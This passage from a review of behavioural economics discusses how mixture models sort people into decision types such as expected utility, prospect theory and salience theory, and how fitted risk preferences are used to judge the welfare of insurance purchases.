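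The 283 participants, mostly students in Lausanne, made 84 or 93 of these choices each. They switched in the predicted direction in 28% of possible cases when the draws were separate and 17% when they were linked, so neither theory could explain the whole pattern. The mixture model classified 38% of people as prospect-theory types, 34% as salience types and 28% as expected-utility types, and almost all of the assignments were clear.

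Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto also fitted each pair of theories to the same choices:

| Theories on the list | Expected utility | Prospect theory | Salience theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility and prospect theory | 35% | 65% | – |
| Expected utility and salience theory | 56% | – | 44% |
| Prospect theory and salience theory | – | 62% | 38% |
| All three | 28% | 38% | 34% |

When the list contained only expected utility and prospect theory, prospect theory described 65% of people. Adding salience theory reduced that share to 38%. The three-model list fitted the data much better than any of the two-model lists.

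The expected-utility type's estimated risk aversion changed more than its share suggests. When prospect theory was the only alternative, the type's coefficient of relative risk aversion was 0.875, which makes a coin flip between $10 and $100 worth about $34. With all three theories on the list, the coefficient was 0.08, which makes the coin flip worth about $53. An adviser choosing between the coin flip and a sure $45 for someone of this type would take the sure amount under the first estimate and the coin flip under the second.

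This probably happened because each type had only one utility curve, so a single expected-utility type could not include both very cautious and nearly risk-neutral people. Another test supports this explanation. When the economists replaced salience theory with regret theory, in which the value of a lottery also depends on the alternative, 94% of the salience types became expected-utility types, 89% of the previous expected-utility types became regret types, and the prospect-theory group barely changed. A person's label could therefore change without any change in their answers. Salience theory did fit the data better than regret theory, which is a reason to prefer it.

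Other theories could explain the choices of some people classified as prospect-theory types. Andreoni and Sprenger (2010), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, found that expected utility worked well for uncertain options but failed near certainty for about 40% of their subjects. They also found strong evidence against prospect theory's probability weighting. If a list has no model for a special preference for certainty, people with that preference may be put in the prospect-theory group.

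Noise can also produce the familiar violations of expected utility. *Stochastic Expected Utility and Prospect Theory in a Horse Race* compares prospect theory with a version of expected utility that includes such noise, and finds two types of people in both Swiss and Chinese data. Wilcox (2016), in *Random Expected Utility and Certainty Equivalents*, addresses a related problem with stated cash values, the kind of answer the Zurich and Beijing participants gave.

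Suppose someone always follows expected utility, but their utility of x dollars is x² half the time and √x the other half. They value a 5% chance of $100 at $22.36 when their utility is x² and at $0.25 when it is √x, or about $11 on average. They value a 95% chance at about $94 on average. A researcher who assumed their utility was always linear would conclude that they give a 5% chance a weight of 11% and a 95% chance a weight of 94%. This matches the pattern prospect theory predicts, even though the person never distorts a probability.

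### Do types carry over to other stakes and tasks?

A decision model is more useful to an adviser if it still applies when the choices change. In *Rationality on the rise*, Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues (2010) tested this by raising the stakes. They asked 153 students in Beijing to value 56 lotteries, half with small prizes and half with prizes of up to about a month's allowance. About 73% of the students distorted probabilities, and the rest behaved much like expected-value maximisers. The Beijing data in *Risk and Rationality* probably come from the same experiment, so the two results are probably not independent.

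The larger stakes made no difference to the minority. The majority became more cautious about gains, mainly because they gave less weight to the chance of winning. Their utility curve hardly changed. A researcher who measured the weights with small prizes and assumed they stayed the same would attribute the extra caution to the utility curve, mistaking a change in the planner for a change in the reward.

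The Lausanne experiment also included a test in which participants chose between a fairly safe lottery and a riskier one, and later stated a cash value for each. People often choose the safe lottery but put a higher value on the risky one. Salience theory can explain these reversals because what each lottery is compared with changes between the two tasks. The versions of expected utility and prospect theory in the study can explain them only as noise.

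After subtracting reversals in the opposite direction, the reversal rate was 43% for salience types, 33% for expected-utility types and 26% for prospect-theory types. These choices had played no part in the sorting, so the result is evidence that the salience label reflects a real difference between people. The model predicted the differences between the types well, with an R² of 0.94, although this is based on only three averages. But it underpredicted the reversal rate by 27 percentage points for every type.

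Predictions for individuals were poor. A person's type and its parameters explained only 5% of the variation between people in how often they reversed. Estimating the parameters separately for each person lowered this to 2.5%, which suggests that the individual estimates had mostly picked up noise. This sorting would be more useful for predicting a group's average behaviour than for advising one of its members.

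None of these tests shows whether people keep the same type over months or years. The York students answered questions over two weeks, but the model held each student's type and preferences fixed throughout. Evidence is mixed on whether measured risk attitudes apply outside the laboratory. *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior* (Schneider and Sutter, 2026) cites many studies in which risk aversion measured in experiments failed to predict real-life behaviour, and others in which it was only weakly related to people's answers to survey questions about risk.

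### Why near-certain assignment is weak evidence

All these mixture models assigned people to types with high probability, including people whose labels changed when the list of types changed. The probabilities add up to 1 across the listed types, so they show only which listed type fits best.

Suppose Kim follows a model that is not on the list and picks the safer lottery 325 times out of 500, or 65% of the time. The list contains only the expected-utility type, who picks it 50% of the time, and the prospect-theory type, who picks it 70% of the time. Kim's answers are more than 400 million times as likely under prospect theory, so the analysis will classify Kim as that type with near certainty. With this many answers, it will do the same for anyone whose rate is clearly above 60%, and it will classify anyone clearly below 60% as an expected-utility type with similar confidence.

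A test of absolute fit could cast doubt on whether Kim fits the 70% type. Someone of that type should pick the safer lottery about 350 times out of 500, with a standard deviation of about 10, so Kim's 325 is surprisingly low. The type probability doesn't reflect this poor fit.

The confident sorting is compatible with Monroe's simulations, in which tests on one person at a time often missed people who distorted probabilities. Those tests check for evidence that a person departs from expected utility, whereas the mixture model estimates which of two types the person is more likely to be. Suppose Lee distorts probabilities slightly and picks the safer lottery 55% of the time. With 100 questions, a standard test of whether Lee's true rate differs from 50% would miss the difference more than 80% of the time. The mixture model would usually misclassify Lee too, and with more confidence. If Lee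 picks the safer lottery 55 times and the two types are equally common, the model gives a 99% probability that Lee is an expected-utility type.

Pooling does help when the list is right, because the researcher can estimate each type's parameters from many people's answers. In simulations of the Lausanne experiment, the mixture model classified at least 95% of people correctly, even when people of the same type differed somewhat. But everyone in those simulations belonged to a listed type, and all the expected-utility types were close to risk-neutral. The simulations therefore did not test whether the model would mistake a very cautious expected-utility maximiser for a salience type.

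### Insurance choices and unknown beliefs

In an experiment, the researcher tells people the probabilities, but insurance customers have to judge their own risks. The researcher also usually sees only one or two insurance choices per household. *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2018) reviews what researchers can learn from such data.

Their main example is a household with a 5% chance of losing $10,000. Suppose it would pay up to $1,500 for full insurance. As with the $1,000 deductible, either a dislike of large losses or an exaggerated weight on the risk could explain this, or some of each. A second policy can separate the two. The table shows what the household would pay for a policy with a $2,500 deductible, if its risk aversion is the same at every level of wealth:

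| Weight on the 5% risk | Coefficient of absolute risk aversion | Would pay for the policy with a deductible |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.000216 | $1,337 |
| 10% | 0.000088 | $1,224 |
| 15% | 0 | $1,125 |

If the household only exaggerates the risk, removing three-quarters of the loss is worth exactly three-quarters of $1,500. If it dislikes large losses, the first part of the cover is worth more than the last, because it removes the worst of the loss. Barseghyan and colleagues prove that for standard utility functions, the amounts a household would pay for two such policies determine both its risk aversion and its weight on the loss. Households don't state these amounts, so researchers must infer them from how choices vary with prices.

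Knowing the weight does not reveal where it comes from. Besides a mistaken belief or a distorted probability, it could reflect a form of disappointment aversion, or a form of loss aversion in which people compare each outcome with what they expected. For a simple risk with probability μ, these two kinds of aversion both give the loss a weight of

μ(1 + Λ(1 − μ)),

where Λ measures the strength of the aversion. With μ = 0.05 and Λ = 1.05, the weight is 10%.

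Most researchers assume that households know their true claim rates, which the researchers estimate from insurers' records, so any mistaken beliefs show up as probability weighting. Choices between lotteries with more than two outcomes could help to separate mistaken beliefs from rank-dependent weighting, because the weights depend on how an outcome ranks, whereas a mistaken belief about an event stays the same whatever the event pays. But no lottery choices can separate rank-dependent weighting from this form of loss aversion, because combining the two gives the same predictions as rank-dependent utility with a different weighting function.

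Field researchers also have to guess which options people considered. Their data usually come from one insurer, so they can't see offers from other companies, and some deductibles are so unpopular that customers may never have thought about them. In one study that Barseghyan and colleagues describe, 13% of households chose an option that no level of risk aversion in the model could explain. When each household makes only one choice, researchers also can't tell whether two households have lasting differences in preferences or just chose differently that day.

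## Welfare calculations: whether the fitted model says what the person wants

Suppose a researcher has found that prospect theory, with the parameters Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, is the right model for someone. The researcher can predict what this person will choose. To judge whether a choice is good for them, the researcher still has to decide which parts of the model describe what the person wants and which describe errors.

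### One insurance policy, several values

Say the person has a 1% risk of losing $1,000 and can insure against it for $20, twice the average loss. With the 1992 parameters, a 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of 0.0397. The loss-aversion factor λ multiplies both sides of the comparison, so we can leave it out:

- Going without insurance: 0.0397 × 1,000^0.88 = 17.3
- Buying insurance: 20^0.88 = 14.0

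Both numbers measure how bad the option is, so the person buys. They would pay up to $25.55.

If the extra weight on the risk is something the person wants, buying at $20 leaves them $5.55 better off. If it is an error, we replace the decision weight of 0.0397 with the actual probability, 0.01. Going without insurance then has a disutility of only 4.4, the same as losing $5.34 for sure, so buying leaves them $14.66 worse off.

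Loss aversion made no difference here because the person saw both options as losses, but whether they look like losses depends on the reference point. Suppose a lease includes the insurance unless the tenant opts out, and the tenant thinks of the $20 as already spent. Opting out then looks like a 99% chance of gaining $20 and a 1% chance of losing $980. Final wealth is the same as before in every case, but λ now matters because opting out mixes a gain with a loss.

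The table shows the highest price at which the insurance is worth having:

| What counts as a want | Premium felt as a loss | Premium seen as already spent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability weighting and loss aversion | $26 | $67 |
| Probability weighting only | $26 | $28 |
| Loss aversion only | $5 | $13 |
| Neither | $5 | $5 |

At a price of $20, the answer depends only on whether probability weighting is part of what the person wants. At $12, an adviser who treats probability weighting as an error still has to decide how to treat loss aversion and the reference point.

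All four rows use the same fitted model, so more data on this person's choices could not support one row over another. Picking a row requires a normative assumption, as excluding the reversed planner did.

### Where to draw the line

Some economists would judge welfare by all of the fitted preferences, including the probability weighting. Glenn Harrison and the philosopher Don Ross defend this view with an idea from Daniel Dennett, who argued that we attribute beliefs and preferences to people to make sense of what they do, and that these do not correspond to separate states of the brain. If he is right, there is no truer utility beneath the probability weighting. The economist should look for an account of someone's preferences and beliefs that the person would endorse, and that account can include a heavy weight on bad outcomes. A person may care more about avoiding the worst case than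 about doing well on average, and this isn't obviously a mistake.

A person may also not endorse the weighting. Someone who has been treating a 1% risk like a 4% risk might be glad to be told. Harrison and Ng (2016), in *Evaluating the Expected Welfare Gain from Insurance*, raise the same possibility about beliefs that a person would revise given better information. Harrison (2024) suggests that a wrong belief about a risk may deserve different treatment from a pessimistic attitude to a known risk. That seems right, but an adviser usually can't tell from insurance records which of the two they are dealing with.

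Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed in 2001 to correct the probability weighting and keep the utility. They regard expected utility as the right standard for decisions even though people don't follow it. The researcher first fits a model that allows for distorted probabilities, so that the distortion doesn't bias the estimated utility function, and then combines that function with the true probabilities. This view has some support in the long run, since someone who buys a hundred policies like the one above, against unrelated risks, pays $2,000 in total to avoid an expected total loss of $1,000.

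Harrison calls this combination illogical because it takes the utility from one model and uses it in another. Harrison thinks an economist who wants expected utility as the standard should fit expected utility to the person's choices and use the resulting utility. But this works poorly for Paul, because expected utility can fit his one-prize choices only by attributing the effect of his distorted probabilities to a curved utility of money. If Paul's weighting is an error, an adviser who uses that utility treats the error as part of what Paul wants. Harrison's objection is more convincing if the weighting is not an error, since Paul's utility is then only part of his attitude to risk.

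Correcting one part of a model can also make the advice worse. In the $1,000 example, the corrected value of $5.34 is below the average loss of $10 because the exponent of 0.88 makes a large loss count for less than its size in dollars. An adviser who removes the weighting but keeps the exponent would turn down insurance at $8. If the exponent is an error too, the insurance is worth $10, and the person's uncorrected choice to buy at $8 was right because the two errors partly cancelled out.

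In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to assess welfare without a fitted model. Roughly, one option is better for a person than another if they sometimes choose it and never choose the other when both are available. The researcher may first discard choices that other evidence indicates were mistakes, for example because the person misread the options. Under this rule, insurance is better for the tenant at any price below $26, since they would choose it however the landlord presents it. Between $26 and $67, they would keep insurance that comes with the lease but would not add it to a lease that lacks it, so the rule does not rank the two options.

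This approach usefully shows when the choices conflict. But it still counts the purchase as acceptable at $20 unless the researcher discards choices that involve small risks, and the researcher would need a reason for discarding them that doesn't come from the choices.

Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti have argued for keeping the model, because choices can be informative about wants even when they are inconsistent. The customer of the lunch app, for example, orders both soup and salad, so a rule that ranks two dishes only if the customer never chooses one of them can't rank these. The model of inattention ranks salad above soup. This works only if that model is correct, so the researcher again needs the right model on the list.

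### Judging purchases by each person's own model

Harrison and Ng applied the first of these views. They asked 111 students to choose one lottery from each of 80 pairs, then used the usual test for distorted probabilities to pick a model for each student. The candidate models were expected utility and three versions of rank-dependent utility, each with a different weighting function.

The same students then made 24 decisions about whether to buy insurance. According to Monroe's 2018 thesis, which re-analyses the data, the starting sum was $20, the possible loss was $15 and premiums ranged from $0.20 to $4.80. The insurance covered the whole loss.

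For each decision, Harrison and Ng used the student's own model to calculate the sure amount that would be as good as going uninsured. If a student would accept $18 in place of the risk, insurance is worth $2 to them. Buying it for $1.50 gives a surplus of $0.50, and turning it down at that price gives −$0.50.

The separate lottery task was necessary because judging whether an insurance purchase was a good decision requires evidence other than the purchase itself. The usual "revealed preference" argument assumes that every purchase shows the buyer wanted the insurance at that price, which would mean nobody could ever make a bad insurance decision.

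The average surplus was $0.28 per decision, and Monroe reproduced this figure. Harrison and Ng also found that people gave up surplus in many decisions, and that the share of people who buy insurance is a misleading measure of how much good it does. Many evaluations of insurance schemes in poor countries rely on that share.

Monroe also sorted the students using a shorter list, with only one version of rank-dependent utility. This gave 52 expected-utility types, 44 rank-dependent types and 15 students who fit neither model. The two groups had nearly the same utility function, with coefficients of relative risk aversion of 0.49 and 0.52, but they differed in how they treated small risks. The rank-dependent group's estimated parameters give a 10% chance of the worse outcome a weight of less than 3%.

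Suppose a typical member of each group has $20 and a 10% risk of losing $15, so the average loss is $1.50. Their estimated parameters give these values for full insurance:

| Standard | Expected-utility type | Rank-dependent type |
|---|---|---|
| Respect the fitted model | $1.94 | $0.53 |
| Correct the weighting, keep the utility | $1.94 | $1.97 |

At a premium of $1.20, buying gives the expected-utility type a surplus of $0.74. It gives the rank-dependent type a surplus of −$0.67 by Harrison and Ng's standard, or +$0.77 if the weighting is an error. Their standard therefore implies that someone whose utility function is risk-averse makes a mistake by buying insurance for less than its average payout. That is hard to accept if the person pays too little attention to small risks.

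The table also shows that an adviser needs to know a person's type if the weighting is part of what the person wants, because the two types should then make different decisions. If the weighting is an error, the two types want almost the same thing and the adviser can treat them alike. The researcher still needs the right model to estimate the utility, as Paul's case shows.

### What happens when the researcher picks the wrong type

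With only 80 choices per person, the usual tests often miss people who distort probabilities. Monroe worked out what this does to welfare estimates by simulating two populations with parameters close to those of the two groups of students. Over the 24 insurance decisions, the true surplus averaged about $15 for expected-utility types and $28 for rank-dependent types. The estimates were usually too low:

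| True type | Type the researcher picks | How often | Average error in estimated surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Expected utility | 88% | −$0.52 |
| Expected utility | Rank-dependent | 12% | −$4.50 |
| Rank-dependent | Rank-dependent | 38% | −$4.40 |
| Rank-dependent | Expected utility | 63% | −$10.09 |

(The percentages are rounded.) These are errors in the researcher's estimates, so none of the simulated people lost this money. The errors could still lead a policymaker to withdraw insurance from people who benefit from it.

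Even when the researcher correctly identified a rank-dependent type, the estimate was $4.40 too low. More data reduced both this error and the chance of picking the wrong type. With 1,040 lottery choices per person, the average error for rank-dependent types fell from $7.91 to $0.31, but few people would answer that many questions.

Monroe also tried the simpler solution of using rank-dependent utility for everyone it could fit, without sorting people first. The average error fell to $5.30 for rank-dependent types and rose from $0.99 to $1.61 for expected-utility types. This lowers the overall average error unless more than about 81% of people follow expected utility. In the Zurich, Beijing and York experiments, only about 20% did.

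Harrison summarises Monroe (2023), *The Welfare Consequences of Individual-level Risk Preference Estimation*, as showing that assigning someone the wrong decision model can substantially change the estimated size of a gain or loss, and less often turns a gain into a loss. Classifying someone as an expected-utility maximiser treats their probability distortion as exactly zero, when the test has only failed to detect any. Harrison now recommends using rank-dependent utility for everyone, unless the researcher has a reason to make expected utility the standard of welfare.

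When one model on the candidate list contains another as a special case, a researcher who wants to measure welfare may do better to drop the smaller model than to choose between them. But if neither model contains the other, as with prospect theory and salience theory, the researcher still has to choose between them or average them.

Monroe's simulations also treat probability weighting as part of what people want, because the "true" surplus of a rank-dependent type includes it. If weighting is an error, the $28 is the wrong target, and an estimate close to it is also wrong.

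### The same purchases with a different statistical method

Gao, Harrison and Tchernis (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and Risk Preferences*, re-analysed the students' choices and followed Monroe's advice to use rank-dependent utility for everyone. They also changed the estimation method. Harrison and Ng had used maximum likelihood, which searches for the set of parameters that best fits a student's choices. For 31 of the 111 students, the search found no usable estimates for the most general version of rank-dependent utility, and for nine of them it failed for every model on the list.

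Gao and colleagues instead used a Bayesian method that weights many possible parameter values for each student by how well they fit. They assumed that each student probably resembles the others, and used the student's own answers to shift the estimate away from the group. This produced an estimate for each of the 111 students.

Most estimates stayed close to the old ones, but some changed a lot. For nine students, the curvature of the utility function reversed, so those who had looked risk-seeking now looked risk-averse, or vice versa. Losses of more than $5 on a single decision almost disappeared, while losses of less than $1 became more common. Overall, the students seemed to have captured a larger share of the surplus available to them.

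The students' purchases were the same in both analyses. They look like better decisions in the second because the standard for judging them changed. The new standard may well be more accurate, since some of the old estimates were implausibly extreme. But the method is designed to pull unusual people's estimates towards the average, so it would also shrink some real losses.

The method also works with less data. Gao and colleagues estimated how much of the available surplus each student had captured. Estimates from a random 20 of each student's 80 answers had a correlation of 0.79 with the estimates from all 80, and using 40 answers raised the correlation to 0.90. The weighting parameters were less stable, and for one of them the correlation was only 0.68 when 40 answers were used. An adviser who respects the whole model can tolerate this, because errors in one parameter often offset errors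 in another, but it is a bigger problem for someone who wants to separate the weighting from the utility.

Harrison describes how a policymaker might use such estimates. If insurers had stopped offering insurance after the twelfth decision to every student whose total surplus was negative by then, the group's total surplus would have risen by 108%. This shows that some people consistently did badly by the standard of their own fitted model. But a typical student fitted with a rank-dependent model who kept buying insurance at $1.20 would have lost the offer, even though the insurance was worth $1.97 to that student if probability weighting is an error.

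### Mistaken people or a mistaken model

Hermanns, Kairies-Schwarz and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity in health insurance choice*, applied the approach to a more complicated decision. In each of 12 rounds, participants chose a health plan from a menu of six or 12 plans that differed in premium, deductible and which of six possible illnesses they covered. Each illness had a known cost and probability. The most expensive had a 1% chance of occurring and cost 2,000 of the 2,300 tokens each participant started with. In a separate task, participants chose between lotteries, and the researchers used these choices to fit rank-dependent utility to each person.

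On average, participants picked plans with higher premiums and more cover than the plan with the best average payoff. They lost welfare whether the researchers measured it by average payoff or by the model fitted to participants' choices, though less than if they had chosen at random.

Results varied widely between people around these averages. Some participants' choices looked poor by average payoff but involved little or no loss by their own fitted model. They seem to have paid for protection that they valued. Others did well by average payoff but badly by their own model, perhaps because they used a simple rule such as taking the lowest premium. A substantial share did badly by both standards. Hermanns and colleagues suggest that these people either made errors or followed a strategy the researchers could not identify.

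That last possibility is a problem for every calculation of this kind. A negative surplus means that someone's insurance choice conflicts with the model fitted to their lottery choices. The person may have made a mistake about insurance, or the model may be wrong about what they want from it, and we can't tell which from the surplus alone.

There is some reason to doubt the models. In *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes*, Jaspersen, Ragin and Sydnor (2019) measured the risk attitudes of 1,730 people and used them to set the parameters of 17 decision models, including expected utility and prospect theory. Each person also made 12 insurance choices. These choices were coherent and correlated somewhat with the measured attitudes, but Hermanns and colleagues note that the attitudes explained only a small part of the variation in what people bought.

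Harrison replies that this confuses predicting purchases with evaluating them. If a standard of welfare predicted every purchase, no purchase could count as a mistake. Harrison also says that many failed predictions concern choices between options worth almost the same, so the supposed mistake costs a few cents. Both points are fair, but they don't establish that the larger disagreements are mistakes. People whose insurance choices are coherent but differ from what their lottery choices imply may want something from insurance that lottery choices don't measure, such as not having to think about the risk.

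Researchers also have to decide which departures from standard theory reflect what people want. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the Welfare of Index Insurance*, studied policies that pay out when an index, such as local rainfall, crosses a threshold. A farmer can lose a crop and receive nothing because the index did not cross the threshold. The risk therefore has two stages, and people often value two-stage risks differently from one-stage risks with the same overall probabilities. Harrison and colleagues call this an inability to process such risks and find that it lowers welfare, but in their calculations they treat probability weighting as a preference. Someone could equally treat probability weighting as the inability and a dislike of insurance that might not pay as a preference.

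Researchers could go back to the participants, show them the choices that conflict with their fitted model, and ask which they would like to change. Harrison and Ross's standard, an account that the person would endorse, seems to call for something like this. If the rank-dependent student learned that a 10% risk had counted for less than 3% in their decisions and then asked for the insurance, that would be a reason to treat the weighting as an error. But the request is also behaviour, so, as with expressions of regret, the researcher has to assume that what people say after reflection is closer to what they want than what they chose before it.
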